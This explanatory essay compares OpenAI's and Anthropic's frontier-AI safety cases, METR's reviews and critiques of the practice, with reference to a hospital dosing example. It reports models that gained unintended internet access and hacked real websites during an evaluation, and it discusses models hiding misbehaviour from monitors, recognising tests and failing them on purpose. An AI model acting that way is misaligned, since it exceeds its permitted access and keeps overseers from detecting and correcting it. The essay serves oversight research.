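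*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies share what they learn from writing safety cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Anthropic made an early attempt at a safety case, as practice for obligations that its own safety policy might later create. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

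*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

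An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation should cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how a sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. The process then runs as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
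3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company prepares to pause every affected run at once.

Step 5 matters because safety cases go out of date. A reviewer of the dosing program might similarly ask who will stop the program if an audit shows that the allergy field is wrong more often than assumed in the safety case.

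By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. These are mostly control arguments. Some are easy to check, such as the company's ability to halt a job's output within 35 seconds, but it is much harder to check that a monitor would recognise every kind of misbehaviour worth halting.

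### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long and detailed argument about misalignment. A computation inside a model counts as misaligned, roughly, if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles that Anthropic set for the model. Anthropic adds up the risk from different kinds of misalignment. For each kind,

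risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The guarded dosing system has a similar formula, and a hospital could measure its terms by checking records and testing the network. Anthropic can't measure most of its terms, so its claims use words such as "low" and "unlikely". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but doubts that it is useful for this reason. He goes on to examine the claims one by one:

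| Anthropic's claim | thezvi's response |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests that such a model might recognise |
| Known misalignment will cause little catastrophic harm | Reasonable, though it leaves out many smaller harms |
| Severe misalignment that shows up in many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Agrees, but thinks awareness of being tested undermines the evidence more than Anthropic allows |
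| Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations will cause little harm | Probably true, but the argument rests mainly on past experience |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Doubts that Anthropic would notice |
| The list of ways in which harm could happen is sufficient | Disagrees, since dealing with eight listed routes doesn't rule out others |

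His doubt about safeguards has a concrete basis. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. This is a strong reason to doubt any argument of the form "we would have noticed", although Anthropic may have improved its monitoring since then.

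Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert misbehaviour were false. Suppose that any one of three safeguards would prevent a disaster, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if a model that is good at hiding its actions would defeat all three, and there is a 5% chance that the model is that good, the chance of disaster is at least 5%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the shared assumption that the model can't hide its actions that well than on any single safeguard.

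### What the reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments and has repeatedly accepted the conclusion without fully accepting the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. It gave weight to the model's weeks of use without a major incident.

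Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were harsher about the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

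Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. The review is severe, which is some evidence that the veto did little harm here, but a reader can't tell whether a company has ever used such a right to stop a review without the public hearing about it.

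METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered automated research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires

In an inability argument, developers reason that a model can't cause a certain harm because tests show that it lacks the skills required. This can be a good argument, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's motives. But it holds only while models lack those skills, and developers are trying to make each new model more skilled.

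Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 400 hours, and the best model can finish tasks that would take that person 25 hours. If the model's limit doubles every four months, it will reach 400 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. A cautious reviewer would want to stop relying on the safety argument well before then, perhaps at 100 hours, which is only eight months away. Reviews also take time. METR published its misalignment review on October 20, more than three months after the July 15 date that Anthropic's report covered.

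A safety argument can also lose its supporting evidence before it becomes false. A test shows that a model lacks a skill only if the model fails it. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

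A model might also fail a test on purpose or gain a skill suddenly. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument. If a developer can no longer show inability, it has to rely on control or trustworthiness, the parts of the August report that METR found least convincing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains one reason they are hard to support. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

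### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who worked on the experiment with 27 versions of one program, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage people to collect evidence that a system is safe and explain away the rest. She preferred hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that the system can cause an accident and try to work out how. In the dosing example, a team writing a safety case might be satisfied that the learner passed 3,000 tests on ordinary patients, while a team asked how the learner could harm someone would probably think of patient A.

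The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. METR's reliance on weeks of use without a major incident has some of the same weakness, especially for a harm that a model might be able to cause only later.

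Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from people rather than from the document. Engineers who never write down their argument can be just as biased, and nobody else can find the mistake. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, call them "risk cases", and concentrate on what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby have likewise argued elsewhere that authors should search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Hazard analysis can also supply part of the evidence in a safety case, so a hospital can use both. Few experiments have tested whether safety cases make systems safer than other methods do.

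The defence is convincing only if someone has a reason to find faults and the power to act on them. For its dissent report, OpenAI assigns one employee to find faults, and it lets several people veto a run, but all of them work for the company whose model they are judging. An outside reviewer such as METR is more independent but usually can't stop anything.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this can be fixed soon. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore opposes, for now, a rule that some people in the industry want, under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis while under great pressure to approve, and companies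 would carry on as before with official approval. He would prefer governments to limit AI progress directly for now, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

His criticism applies mainly to using safety cases as the only check on AI development. It doesn't show that companies should stop writing them, and Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform how fast AI develops. Outsiders have already used published cases to find a miscounted survey answer and a shared assumption that, if wrong, could defeat several safeguards at once. But his central point is hard to answer at present, because auditors have no agreed list of what to ask for when a model could cause a catastrophe, and therefore no clear basis for refusing to approve it. For the dosing program, by contrast, an auditor can ask for the proof about the guard and the error rate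 of the notes reader.
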